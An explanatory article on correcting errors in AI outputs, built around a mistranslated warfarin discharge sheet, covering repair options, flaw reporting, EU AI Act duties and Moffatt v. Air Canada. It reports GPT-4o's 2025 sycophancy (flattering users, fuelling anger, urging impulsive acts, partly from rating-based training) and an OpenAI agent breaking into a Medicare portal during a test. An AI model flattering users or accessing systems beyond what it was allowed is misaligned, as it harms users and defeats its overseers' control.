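> This is a correction to your discharge sheet of 20 March. Your sheet says "Tome 2,5 mg de warfarina once al día". The word "once" is a mistake. The correct dose is 2.5 mg ONE time a day, in the evening. If you have taken more than this, do not take another tablet, and call us now on the number below. We speak Spanish. If you are bleeding or have hit your head, go to the emergency department and bring this letter. If you have taken one dose a day, carry on. Do not stop taking warfarin without asking us. Our translation program made this mistake after an update. We are checking the rest of your sheet and will call you by Friday.

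A person should translate the notice, because the translation program produced the faulty sheets. The family doctor and the pharmacist need a separate version with the patient's name, the dates and the possible overdose.

### Repairing the system

While some staff call patients, others have to stop new wrong sheets. The hospital and its vendor can combine several repairs:

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
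|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the previous version | Minutes to days, if the vendor still offers it | Everything the update changed | Brings back the errors that the update had fixed |
| Temporary rule that holds suspect outputs | Hours | Only the fault it describes | False alarms, and staff may forget to remove it |
| Changed prompt, glossary or source text | Hours to days | Potentially every output | May change sentences that were correct |
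| Retraining | Weeks to months | Faults that no simple rule describes | May cause new errors, so the vendor has to test everything again |
| New regression test | Hours | Future versions | Repairs nothing by itself |

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. The hospital could save the English lines from the 60 wrong sheets and run them through each new version before it goes live. Wu judged that guards added after an incident would prevent most repeats.

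Rolling back an update may be less safe than keeping it and catching the errors it introduced. Suppose the old version made 200 harmful errors a month, and the update removed 50 of these but added about 43 "once" errors, for a total of about 193. Rolling back would return the total to 200. If the hospital instead kept the new version and held every sheet with "once" on a dosing line, only about 150 errors would reach patients, and about three sheets a month would be held unnecessarily.

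This works because one line of code describes the fault exactly. When nobody can describe a fault precisely or tell how far it extends, rollback is the better choice.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a fault of this kind in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

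| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving. Late that night, it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman announces that the rollback is complete for free users and still under way for paying ones |
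| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) includes Altman's message. Changing the prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automatic tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI later said that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

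The trial users' approval was also weak evidence because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and a model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test that measures it. OpenAI believes the ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and admitted that its release notes had too little information. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI told users that it had returned them to an earlier version and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it promised to test for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release, and list known limitations with each update.

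Neither notice told users how to recognise an affected conversation or what to do if they had acted on bad advice. Calling ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been impractical, but OpenAI could probably have labelled the saved conversations from those days.

### Reports from users and outsiders

The pharmacist's call stopped the "once" error, so the hospital should make such calls easy. It could let people send a photograph of the sheet, and one named person should read the reports every day.

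Outsiders who find a flaw in a commercial AI model often have nowhere to send it. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and their colleagues proposed a system for such reports. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

- **A standard report form.** It borrows from software security, and should help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. Reporters would follow rules such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
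- **Safe harbours.** Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, or to close their accounts.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This would be a public clearing house for known flaws and for what developers have done about them.

Longpre says that people who find a flaw currently either email the company and never hear back, or post about it on social media to shame the company. Neither ensures that anyone fixes the flaw.

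The coordination centre matters because one flaw can affect many systems. If 30 hospitals use the same translation program, all 30 may have patients with "once" on their sheets. The pharmacist's call reaches only one hospital, but a central register could alert the other 29. Publishing a security flaw before anyone has repaired it could also help attackers, so the centre would have to decide when to release each report. When Stanford HAI described the proposal in April 2025, the team was still building a prototype website and looking for partners to try out the centre.

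### The cost of slow notice

A report also has to reach someone who will act on it, as the Australian government learned in 2026. The delay in that case raises the same questions as a late correction notice, although the case concerned an AI agent's unauthorised actions rather than a wrong answer.

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament:

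| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email about 36 hours later |
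| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, 55 to document the incident and another 29 to send the email. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected to the use of a public mailbox. The government was partly responsible for the delay, since its own minister admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

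The damage seems to have been small. The agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". But nobody could have known this in August, and the portal stayed open to the same attack for another month.

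A company has reason to investigate before notifying anyone, because a false alarm wastes other people's time and can cause panic. It can still warn people early by sending two notices. The first states what has happened, what the recipient should do now and what is still uncertain, and the second follows when the investigation is complete. The hospital could call the warfarin patients as soon as it has confirmed the error on their sheets, without waiting to learn why the program left "once" untranslated.

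### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this for high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally.

| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider | If it has reason to believe that a system breaks the Act, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, also investigate the causes and inform the authorities |
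| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider immediately |

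Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 sets maximum time limits for reporting them, but the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

These duties do not yet apply. The Act's original dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028.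 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses of stand-alone high-risk systems.

Even then, a general translation program at an EU hospital would probably fall into neither group. The four articles require notices to deployers, distributors, providers and authorities, but not to the people who received a wrong output, such as patients.

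The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 comes closer to requiring a correction notice. A manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened, and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. When it corrects or recalls a device for safety reasons, it must also send users a field safety notice that identifies the device, explains the fault without understating the risk, and tells them what to do. As adopted, Article 73 of the AI Act leaves most incidents with AI medical devices to these rules.

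### Who pays for a wrong answer

People harmed by a wrong output can also use ordinary liability law, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

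Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told Moffatt, and that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

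A year earlier, in February 2023, an Air Canada employee had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline was prepared to repair the system, but it still refused to pay the fare difference to Moffatt, who had reported the fault.

The decision does not bind other courts, and a case about a patient's injury would raise harder questions, such as whether the error in the sheet caused the bleeding. But the decision suggests that a standing disclaimer is a weak defence. If a correct policy one click away didn't protect the airline, a disclaimer at the bottom of a Spanish sheet may not protect a hospital whose patient can't read the English original.
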